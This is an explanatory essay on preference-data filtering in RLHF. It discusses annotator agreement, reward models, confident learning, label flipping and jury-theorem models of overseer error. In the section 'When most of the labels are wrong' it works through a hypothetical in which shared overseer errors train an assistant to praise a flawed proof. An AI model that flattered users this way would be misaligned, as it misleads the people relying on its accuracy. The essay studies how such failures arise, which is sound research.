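# Does filtering out ambiguous preference data remove the cases where overseers are wrong?

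## Preference comparisons and what it means for an overseer to be wrong

After its first round of training, a language model predicts text, and it will continue a false or abusive passage as readily as a useful one. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on judgments about which answers are better. Each judgment is recorded as a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking one answer as better. The overseer is whoever supplies the label, and may be a crowd worker, a hired expert or another AI model. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the feedback often no longer comes from humans. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert reports that many teams new to the method use AI judges instead, and that the mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown.

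Overseers often disagree about which of two answers is better. Many developers respond by discarding comparisons on which overseers split, or on which a model trained on their labels has low confidence, hoping to remove the mistakes too. Whether that works depends on what counts as a mistake, which isn't obvious for a choice between two answers.

### From a choice to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected one of the early public preference datasets. A crowd worker typed a message to a model, saw two candidate replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The worker also marked how strong the preference was. Anthropic left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

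Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, reprint a comparison from this dataset. The prompt asks how to study for a test efficiently. One reply is a paragraph of ordinary advice to break the material into parts, review it regularly and avoid distractions. The other reply, which is labelled as the preferred one, reads in full, "That's a tough one."

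A reward model turns choices like this into numbers. It is usually a language model with an extra final layer, so that it outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving ratings from paired contests. It gives the probability that an overseer prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

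The probability that each answer is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down, and the push is strongest when the model currently scores the rejected answer higher.

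So the label on the study question trains a reward model to favor the useless reply, but other comparisons in the dataset presumably reward useful replies and outweigh it. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, and the average gap on this comparison was −5.86. By the formula, that gap gives the recorded choice a probability of about 0.3%.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its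 probability under the starting version. Under either method, the assistant learns the error in a wrong label unless other labels outweigh it.

### How often judges agreed

Two judges choosing at random would agree on half of all comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed on about 63%, in a sample of about 320 comparisons that they suspected was unusually poor. Two OpenAI papers found higher agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labelers who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports 72% agreement among labelers who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and 73% between those labelers and the researchers. These figures come from judgments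 of models far weaker than today's, but they shaped the belief that a sizeable share of preference data is noise.

An agreement rate of 73% does not mean that overseers were right 73% of the time or wrong 27% of the time. Two overseers who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, even when the longer answer is worse, while two who like different poems can disagree without either being mistaken. Ouyang and colleagues' data give a small reason not to equate agreement with accuracy, since a second group of labelers, hired without the screening test that the first group had passed, agreed with one another more often (77.3%).

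Agreement also depends on the instructions annotators receive. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments, reports that agreement in its quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Researchers and annotators had at first disagreed about, for example, whether an answer must be correct to count as harmless, and the researchers rewrote the criteria. The increase is good evidence that the annotators learned to apply the researchers' rules, but it is no evidence about whether those rules were right.

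Low agreement and a gap between consensus and quality also appear in more recent datasets. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how far AI assistants support human agency, had 468 crowd workers assess 900 responses. Individual workers' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the workers' average. When the researchers read through cases where the humans and the AI judge disagreed, they tended to side with the AI, and suspected that the workers had lacked knowledge or time. This is an impression from manual reading, without an answer key, but it is the kind of case in which a crowd's average can be wrong.

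### What an overseer can be wrong about

Some comparisons depend on a fact that anyone could look up. In a test case from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed, but says there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) Anthropic's reward models strongly favoured the fluent reply. The company's researchers wrote both replies by hand, so the example lies outside the reward models' training data, but an overseer in a hurry could easily make the same choice. Even here, judging that choice wrong requires a rule as well as the correct numbers, namely that an honest non-answer is better than a mostly sound answer with false numbers in it. The fluent reply is the wrong choice under Anthropic's instruction to its workers that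 "lying isn't helpful".

In other comparisons, no single fact settles which response is better, but the overseer would reach a verdict after more thought or with an expert's help. Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without a mother at her side. One summary says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. The other contains nothing false, but reduces the post to a fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. The instructions ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy, but warned that there were no hard and fast rules for trading them off. A labeler who reread them might well have changed sides. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, and about 95% of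 the time where they had discussed the comparisons. Some of that rise may come from people giving way to one another, but it suggests that a good part of their disagreement could be resolved.

A more direct way to look for mistakes of this kind is to have people judge their own past work. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached. They did not uphold about 11% of what they had written, and 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that was no longer upheld by the annotators who gave it.

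Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data with two definitions of error. When they counted any label that differed from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. Some of that difference is built in, because the marker for ambiguity came from the annotation patterns. When they instead counted labels that the same annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People who dissented on an ambiguous item mostly stood by their label when they saw the item again. Whether preference data behave the same way is an open question, but anyone who treats dissent from the majority as error is using the first definition, and the two definitions can give opposite results.

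Some comparisons are matters of taste. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI model, and asks which is better. Two readers may still disagree after learning every relevant fact and reflecting at length. An overseer who simply prefers the other poem has not made a mistake, but one who misclicks has, because he would take the label back if asked.

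Whether a preference label can be wrong or is only a matter of taste depends partly on why the developer asked for it. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then a label is wrong if the designers would have chosen otherwise. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature, so that their vote settles the matter without having to match any outside standard. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is a sensible check for the first role and for evidence about facts, but not when the aim is to record a population's views or let its representatives decide, because a split vote may then be the right result.

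In practice, this changes which comparisons count as matters of taste. A company that hires people to apply its house style makes its own considered verdict the standard, and a labeler can be wrong about that verdict even when judging poems about goldfish. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning their model to their own preferences as researchers. From here on, taste means the remaining cases, where neither a fact nor a considered verdict makes one answer better, and so an overseer cannot be wrong.

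### Kinds of error, and four things to measure

Overseers' mistakes can be independent or shared. An *independent error*, such as a misclick, does not make another overseer more likely to make the same mistake. A *shared error* is one that most overseers make on the same comparison, in the same direction. Bai and colleagues mention that their workers, whom they did not expect to do much fact-checking, often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Three such workers would probably have outvoted a fourth who clicked the link.

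A *patterned error* is one that can be predicted from the content of the comparison, so a reward model can learn to reproduce it. If most overseers prefer replies with links, even dead ones, their error is both patterned and shared. An error can also have only one of these properties. One overseer's bias toward long answers is patterned, but other overseers may not share it. Most overseers may also misremember the same obscure date, which is a shared error, but a model may learn nothing from it about other prompts.

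These distinctions split the question of whether filtering removes overseers' mistakes into four questions, each of which an experiment with a trusted answer key can answer. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons that each have a right answer, 200 of the labels are wrong, and a filter discards 300 comparisons, 120 of them wrongly labelled.

1. What share of all the errors did the filter remove? Here 120 of 200, or 60%.
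2. What share of the kept labels is still wrong? Here 80 of 700, about 11%, down from 20%. The remaining 89% is the *purity* of the kept data.
3. What share of the discarded labels was right? Here 180 of 300, again 60%.
4. On the discarded comparisons, would a stronger model have known better than the overseers? Nothing in the counts above settles this. It takes a test of the stronger model on those very cases.

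A developer with these numbers could truthfully report much cleaner data, even though most of the discarded labels were correct. Comparisons that are purely a matter of taste are not included in the first three counts, because their labels can't be wrong.

The case for filtering is that an ambiguous label carries little information and a wrong one trains the reward model to prefer the worse answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the ten reward models on average scored the rejected answer higher in about a quarter of the comparisons. Training only on the lowest-scoring fifth of the data hurt performance on held-out comparisons, and training only on the next fifth gave accuracy near chance. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16% of the 500 lowest-scoring held-out comparisons, against 96% of the 500 highest-scoring. This is strong evidence that bad labels are concentrated at the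 bottom of the ranking, though GPT-4 is another judge and may share some of the reward models' biases.

This kind of filter may miss errors because it detects only disagreement and doubt, and an overseer can be wrong without either. If a labeler had picked the fluent reply about the electors, the reward model would have scored that reply much higher too, and a filter that keeps clear-cut comparisons would have kept the mistaken label. The filter may also discard the hard cases that a stronger model could have learned the most from. Stiennon and colleagues tried dropping their labelers' low-confidence choices and found that those labels were less useful than the confident ones but still better to include than to leave out.

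## How filters decide which comparisons to drop

A filter needs a score for how doubtful each comparison is. If several people labelled the same comparison, the score can come from how much they disagreed or from how strong they said their preference was. If only one person labelled it, a model has to produce the score. The source of the score affects which comparisons are dropped, because the ones people disagree on are often not the ones a model is uncertain about.

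### When several people labelled each comparison

Nvidia has published the exact rules it used to filter its HelpSteer preference datasets. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each of two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Three people rated each pair at first, and if their ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Nvidia kept the three annotations that agreed best. If the remaining ratings of either answer still differed by more than 2 points, it dropped the pair, which removed about 10% of pairs. Over the whole project, Nvidia and its contractor threw out about half of all annotations, including the work of people who consistently disagreed with their colleagues.

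The rule checks the ratings of each answer separately, so it can miss a disagreement about which answer is better. Suppose three annotators give answer A 2, 3 and 4 points, and give answer B 4, 3 and 2. No two ratings of the same answer differ by more than 2, so the pair stays, although the first annotator clearly prefers B and the third clearly prefers A. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the complete annotations, including those for the pairs that Nvidia left out of its release. In 24% of the pairs, annotators favored different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. That is over twice the share that the rule removed, so many of those pairs must have stayed in, with the dissenting ratings either averaged with the others or discarded as outliers.

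For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia had annotators compare the two answers directly, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so that annotators had to choose one. Nvidia again took the three most similar scores and dropped the comparison if they spanned more than 2 points. Scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be dropped because the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points. Nvidia then averaged the three scores, rounded the result to a whole number, and left out of training every comparison that came to 0. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 pass the first step but average −0.33, which rounds to 0. The first step removed 10% of the comparisons and the second removed 22% of the rest, leaving 7,118.

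Together, these rules let a comparison reach the reward model exactly when the three most similar annotators chose the same answer, however strongly they felt about it. If the three scores favor different answers, the lowest is −1 or less and the highest is 1 or more. They can then stay within 2 points only if every score is −1 or 1, in which case the average is a third of a point from 0 and rounds to 0, so the comparison is dropped. If the three scores favor the same answer, they span at most 2 points and average at least 1 in size, so the comparison always passes.

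The filter doesn't require all the annotators to agree. Scores of −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1 pass because the closest three are the 1s. The recorded label is that the second answer is slightly better, even though two of the five annotators thought it was much worse.

Nvidia reports that agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first step and to 0.878 after the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It takes this as a sign of reliable data. Much of the rise is automatic, because the filter removes disagreement and the statistic measures what is left. If three annotators chose by tossing coins, they would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time, and keeping only those comparisons would produce perfect agreement.

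*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rules to a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, with specialist annotators for science, code and languages other than English. It also drops any comparison for which even one annotator said that neither answer was valid. Meta handled such cases differently when it taught its Llama 3 models to use tools such as search engines. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators who found major problems in both candidate messages edited one of them, so the data gained a correction instead of losing the case.

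Nvidia dropped comparisons with large disagreements from HelpSteer3, reasoning that the task was probably "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. Nobody is wrong when annotators differ only in taste, but annotators who missed something important are wrong, and another annotator may have noticed what they missed. The filter drops both kinds of comparison because the spread of the scores is the same.

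Ratings of preference strength also depend on who gives them. In HelpSteer3, one contractor's annotators rated the general, science and code prompts, and their scores cluster around −2 and 2. Another contractor's annotators rated the non-English prompts, and their scores cluster around 0. Nvidia suspects that the first contractor trained its annotators, perhaps inadvertently, to give stronger ratings, though the non-English prompts may also have been easier and the answers closer in quality. Either way, a margin filter with one cut-off for the whole dataset will remove a larger share of the non-English comparisons. If the contractors' habits are the cause, that difference will be unrelated to errors.

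### When each comparison has only one label

A dataset with one label per comparison cannot show whether other people would have disagreed. To find doubtful labels in it, a developer has to train a model on some set of labels and check the probability it assigns to each recorded choice. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that probability from the gap between the two answers' scores. Selective DPO is one such method, and it drops the comparisons that are hardest for a model to learn.

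In the largest published example, researchers at the company Skywork AI started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how they cut these to 26 million. They first built a smaller collection in which people verified some labels, and language models that had been shown similar verified comparisons labelled others. They then trained two reward models, one on the language models' labels and a "gold" one on the verified labels alone. In the rest of the data, they kept a label if the gold model agreed with it and either the other reward model or a group of language-model judges did too.

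"Agreed" here means only that the recorded choice got a probability above 50%, so a label to which both models give a 51% probability stays. Skywork's rule checks the direction of the label, not how close the call was, and a comparison between two nearly equal answers can pass it easily. By contrast, a margin filter that uses only the size of the gap drops the close calls and keeps clear-cut labels even when they point the wrong way.

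A reward model's uncertainty is also a poor guide to where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and tested it on held-out comparisons. The model's predicted ratings for the two answers were 1.57 points apart on average where annotators agreed on the better answer. The gap was still 1.22 points where annotators diverged, and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. It was clearly smaller, at 0.86, only where most annotators had called a tie. Individual comparisons vary a lot around these averages, but a cut-off chosen to remove the ties would probably keep many of the sharpest disagreements, which the developer would then think of as clear-cut cases.

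### Confident learning

Confident learning is a general method for finding wrong labels with a model. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described it in *Confident Learning* (2021) for classification tasks, such as sorting photographs by what they show. It also applies to comparisons if "A is better" and "B is better" are treated as the two classes.

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and have it predict the labels of the fifth, and repeat this until every comparison has a probability from a model that never saw its label. A model that has seen a wrong label may simply have memorized it.
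2. For each class $j$, compute a threshold, which is the model's average confidence in $j$ over the set $X_j$ of comparisons with that label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

3. Make a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each label the model might prefer. For a comparison with label $i$, find a class $j$ whose probability reaches its threshold $t_j$, and add one to the cell in row $i$ and column $j$. If both classes reach their thresholds, use the more probable one. If neither does, leave the comparison out of the table.
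4. Scale each row up so that it adds up to the number of comparisons with that label. The cells off the diagonal, where the recorded label and the model's label differ, now estimate how many labels are wrong.
5. Prune. The simplest version drops every comparison that landed off the diagonal in step 3. Other versions drop as many comparisons as step 4 estimated, starting with those where the model is most confident that the label is wrong.

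Suppose 500 comparisons are labeled A and both thresholds are 0.7. If the model gives B a probability of 0.82 on one of them, that comparison is counted as a likely error. If the probability is 0.62, the comparison is left out of the count, even though the model rates B as more likely than A. If 360 of the 500 are counted as A and 40 as B, scaling those 400 up to 500 gives an estimate of 50 wrong labels. The thresholds are based on the model's average confidence because models often give a class probabilities that are too high or too low, and a fixed threshold would then flag too many labels or too few.

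Northcutt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the method finds exactly the wrong labels, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat off. The central assumption is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and not on the particular example:

$$p(\text{recorded label} \mid \text{true label}, x) = p(\text{recorded label} \mid \text{true label})$$

The assumption that noise depends only on the class can be a fair approximation for photographs. People mistake foxes for dogs more often than for teapots, and the rate may not vary too much from one fox to the next. The assumption is much harder to believe for comparisons. Which answer is labeled A and which B is usually arbitrary, so noise that depends only on the class would mean the same error rate on every comparison, apart from any annotator habits such as favoring the answer read last. An overseer would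 have to be as likely to err about a point of tax law as about the study tips in the previous section.

A developer can still run the method, and the table's off-diagonal cells will hold the comparisons where the model confidently predicts a different label from the one given. Whether those labels are wrong depends on whether the model's predictions are right, and the model learned to predict overseers' preferences from those same labels.

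### Voting by ten reward models

The ten-model experiment on Anthropic's data, described above, is a simpler filter of the same family. The final version of the paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), rejects noise methods that ignore the individual example as unsuited to preferences. The ten models differed only in the random order in which they saw the comparisons. Unlike the models in confident learning, these had already trained on the labels they were scoring. Training pulls a model towards the recorded choices, yet the models' average gap still went against the label on about a quarter of the comparisons, and on about 15% in OpenAI's summarization data.

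When people call preference data ambiguous, they usually mean the comparisons in the middle, where the average gap is close to zero. In one of them, a user asks for help setting up a running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average gap is 0.0027. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 54% of the 500 held-out comparisons nearest to zero. If GPT-4 is the standard, a filter that removes the middle therefore discards slightly more right labels than wrong ones, while one that removes the bottom, where GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels, discards about five wrong labels for every right one. Developers who say they remove ambiguous data may be doing either.

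The ten models' gaps varied least in the middle of the ranking, where the ambiguous cases are, and most at the two ends. All ten gaps were close to zero on the running question. They varied much more on a request for a singer's home address, although the average gap strongly favored the refusal.

If the labels at the bottom are mostly wrong, a developer can reverse them instead of dropping them. Training on the lowest fifth alone had done harm, but when Wang and colleagues flipped those labels, the reward model did about as well as one trained on an ordinary slice of the data. The lowest fifth therefore contained information that was usable once the labels were reversed. When they kept the whole dataset and flipped only the lowest tenth, accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed stable late in training, whereas without any correction it peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell.

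Wang and colleagues then trained assistants with these reward models and had a version of GPT-4 compare the results on 100 prompts of each kind. On prompts that tried to elicit harmful replies, the assistant trained with flipped labels won 66 times and lost 10 against the one trained without correction. On ordinary requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20, with 60 ties. They suggest that the errors were concentrated in the comparisons about harm. This is plausible, because overseers judging a rude or dangerous request have to decide whether refusing is better than answering.

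Flipping clearly moved the models closer to GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 is a sensible check because it agreed with human evaluators 91% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (93%). Agreement with held-out labels is weaker evidence because those labels come from the same pool of workers. On the original held-out labels, the uncorrected reward model reached a higher peak than the corrected ones, but this advantage vanished once GPT-4 had cleaned the test set. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected model had learned to reproduce the workers' mistakes.

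### Which kinds of noise a margin filter removes

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) created the label errors themselves, so they could check which ones a filter caught. They trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of answers. They used the reward model's scores to label the better answer in each pair, then corrupted some of the labels in one of three ways.

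*Random noise* flips every label with the same probability. *Stochastic noise* imitates an overseer who is less reliable on close calls. If the better answer's true score is higher by $d$, the label is wrong with probability

$$\sigma(-d/\gamma) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d/\gamma}}$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means a sloppier overseer. *Gaussian noise* adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing them, which also affects mainly the close calls.

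Gao and colleagues trained assistants on the labels with DPO and found that the three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal rates. They measured harm by the win rate, which is how often the trained assistant's answers beat those of its starting version. Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, but by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were wrong. Training still helped a little when 45% of the labels were wrong.

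The filter dropped comparisons whose two answers had scores too close together, with the cut-off expressed as a probability. At a cut-off of 0.8, or a score gap of about 1.39, it removed more than half the data, but the assistants still improved at every rate of stochastic or Gaussian noise. With random noise, the filter left the share of wrong labels unchanged and the assistants did not improve. At 0.99, so little data was left that the assistants got worse under every kind of noise.

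Under stochastic noise, a label is more likely to be wrong when the true gap is small. Gao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 to get 20% wrong labels in the summarization task. At that setting, a comparison with a true gap of 0.5 has a 36% chance of being mislabeled, and one with a gap of 2 has a 10% chance. If the filter drops everything below 1.39, every comparison it keeps has less than an 18% chance of being mislabeled. Under random noise the chance is 20% at every gap, so dropping the close calls doesn't reduce the share of wrong labels.

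Random flips got past the filter even though it used the true scores. It evidently used only the size of the gap between scores and ignored which answer the label favored, since its lowest setting, 0.5, drops nothing. Comparing the true scores with the recorded labels would have caught every flip. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that dropping comparisons with close scores removes errors when the errors cluster in those comparisons.

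Real overseers make more mistakes on close calls, so the claim is useful. But all three kinds of noise are independent errors that don't depend on what the answers are about. The filter also had access to the true scores, which no developer has. A developer's reward model gets its scores from the overseers' labels, so if most overseers make the same mistake on the same kind of prompt, the model will learn that mistake as a clear preference.

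### When most of the labels are wrong

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons in which a user asks whether a flawed mathematical proof works. One answer praises the proof as correct, and the other points out the flaw. Most overseers don't find the flaw themselves and are swayed by the confident praise, so 800 labels favor the flattering answer and 200 favor the accurate one.

A reward model trained on these labels cannot distinguish the comparisons that went to the careful overseers from the rest. Its best prediction is that the flattering answer wins with a probability of 0.8, a score gap of about 1.39 in favor of flattery. The developer then drops every label to which the model assigns a probability below 0.75. This keeps all 800 wrong labels, which get 0.8, and removes all 200 right ones, which get 0.2. The share of correct labels in this part of the data falls from 20% to zero.

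| What the developer does | Wrong labels left | Right labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 800 | 200 |
| Drops labels with a probability below 0.75 | 800 | 0 |
| Drops comparisons where neither answer reaches 0.75 | 800 | 200 |
| Flips labels with a probability below 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Drops labels that a model trained on correct labels finds improbable | 0 | 200 |

The third row shows a filter of the kind Gao and colleagues tested, which uses only the size of the gap. It does nothing here because every comparison looks equally clear-cut. Flipping is the worst choice because it turns the 200 correct labels into errors.

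More elaborate versions of the same filters don't help. Ten reward models trained on these labels would all learn roughly 0.8, because voting averages out random differences between training runs and the error is in the labels. Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't help either, because those labels also split 80 to 20. If these 1,000 comparisons were the whole dataset, confident learning would set its thresholds at 0.68 (the average of 0.8 for 800 labels and 0.2 for 200), estimate that 20% of the labels were wrong, and flag the 200 correct labels as the wrong ones. In a larger dataset where the model is usually more than 80% sure, the thresholds would be higher and confident learning would keep all 1,000.

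An assistant trained on the unfiltered labels would already have learned to flatter, but the filter removed the only evidence against flattery. Because the remaining labels all favor the flattering answer, training can push the score gap far beyond 1.39, and a larger gap can outweigh more of an answer's other faults. Meanwhile, if the developer filters the held-out set in the same way, the reward model's agreement with the held-out labels on these prompts will rise from 80% to 100%.

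It is hard to tell from a filter's output how often this happens in real data. In the experiment with ten reward models, GPT-4 agreed with the label rather than the models on about 80 of the 500 lowest-ranked comparisons, and those are candidates for the flawed-proof case. GPT-4 may have missed others because it has the same bias toward flattery.

The last row of the table shows the solution, which is to judge the labels with a model trained on better labels. In Skywork's experiments, people who checked samples of the two-model filter's decisions agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its flips. When the filter was one of the company's older reward models, they agreed with 69% of the labels it kept and 57% of its flips, so 43% of its flips replaced a label that people agreed with.

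Liu and colleagues also ran the first stage of their process without human guidance, filtering with only a reward model and language-model judges. After eight rounds, the resulting reward model averaged 74.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 72.2 with no filtering and 79.0 with filtering guided by verified labels. Flipping the rejected labels raised the score with guided filtering by 3 to 5 points in every round, reaching 83.0 in the last. Without guidance, flipping lowered the score in six of the eight rounds.

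But human judgment alone was not enough to make a good reference. In a separate test, Skywork's annotators curated three similar batches of comparisons under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, as crowd workers usually do, their work raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also had to check facts with a search engine and have code run before accepting it, and could consult other AI models, the score rose by 3.2 points. An annotator who saw only the conversation and the answers would probably also have missed the flaw in the proof.

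## What agreement can reveal about error, with a worked example

In the flawed-proof example, four out of five overseers made the same mistake, so every filter that relied on their labels kept the wrong label. But when overseers make mistakes independently, their agreement is good evidence that a label is right. The oldest result of this kind is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785.

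### Judges who err independently

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his two assumptions, which are that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. The theorem is that, under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group and approaches one.

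If each judge is right 85% of the time, a single judge mislabels 15% of comparisons, a majority vote of three mislabels 6.1%, and a majority vote of five mislabels 2.7%. An agreement filter also works well under these assumptions. Three judges all agree on 62% of comparisons, and about 0.5% of those labels are wrong.

The filter is wasteful even so. When two judges outvote a third, and each is right with probability $p$, the chance that the majority is right is

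$$\frac{p^2(1-p)}{p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2} = p$$

The dissenting vote cancels out one of the two majority votes, so a two-to-one majority is exactly as reliable as one judge. Therefore, 85% of the labels the filter discards are right.

If $p$ is below one half, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. When each judge is right 20% of the time, the majority vote is wrong on 90% of comparisons with three judges and 94% with five.

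### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Labels from better judges should count for more. Dawid and Skene (1979), working on patient records, showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers.

With two possible answers, the idea fits in one formula. Suppose judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever answer is better, and let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. Put the rate at which judges $i$ and $j$ agree on the same scale, as $c_{ij} = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1$. If their errors are independent, then $c_{ij} = a_i a_j$. Three judges give three such equations, and solving them gives

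$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $a_1$ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

The equations have another solution, with all the signs reversed. Judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. To choose between the solutions, a developer has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

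Dawid and Skene's full procedure also allows a judge's error rates to depend on the true answer. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against that guess. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability that each label is the true one, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

The most probable label can differ from the one most annotators chose. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two mediocre annotators choose category 1 and a better one chooses category 2. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 11%, partly because category 2 is more common. If the categories were equally common, that probability would still be only 34%.

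All this depends on assumptions about how judges go wrong. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption as independence given the true label, meaning that once the right answer is fixed, one judge's label carries no information about another's. The model also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same on every item with the same true label, much like the assumption that made confident learning a poor fit for comparisons. Finally, it assumes that every item has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the model to safety ratings on which people legitimately differ, and found that it treated the dissenters as incompetent.

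When errors are dependent, the model's estimates are wrong in a predictable direction. Torrance (1994), in a master's thesis on medical tests, found that methods of this family underestimate the error rates of observers who err together and usually overestimate those of independent observers in the same group. The formula shows why. If judges 1 and 2 share a bias, they agree more often, so $c_{12}$ rises, which raises their estimates. Judge 3's formula has $c_{12}$ in the denominator, so judge 3's estimate falls, and the judge without the bias looks less reliable than the two who share it.

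### Three judges and two kinds of comparison

Judges can make the same mistake without talking to each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that when jurors see the same evidence, their judgments are often not independent, even conditional on the truth. This may also apply to the overseers of a comparison, since they all read the same two answers.

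In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in security camera footage. Jurors who decide most cases correctly will usually get this one wrong, and adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely. AI judges also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

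In a small model of this situation, three judges label every comparison. On the 90% of comparisons that are ordinary, each judge is right with probability 0.85. On the other 10%, which are misleading, each judge is right with probability 0.2. The judges err independently within each kind, but their errors are correlated across the whole dataset. A judge is wrong 21.5% of the time overall, but 39% of the time when another judge is wrong, because one error makes it more likely that the comparison is misleading.

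In 10,000 comparisons, the expected counts, rounded, are as follows.

| Judges who are right | Ordinary | Misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5,527 | 8 | 5,535 |
| Two | 2,926 | 96 | 3,022 |
| One | 516 | 384 | 900 |
| None | 30 | 512 | 542 |

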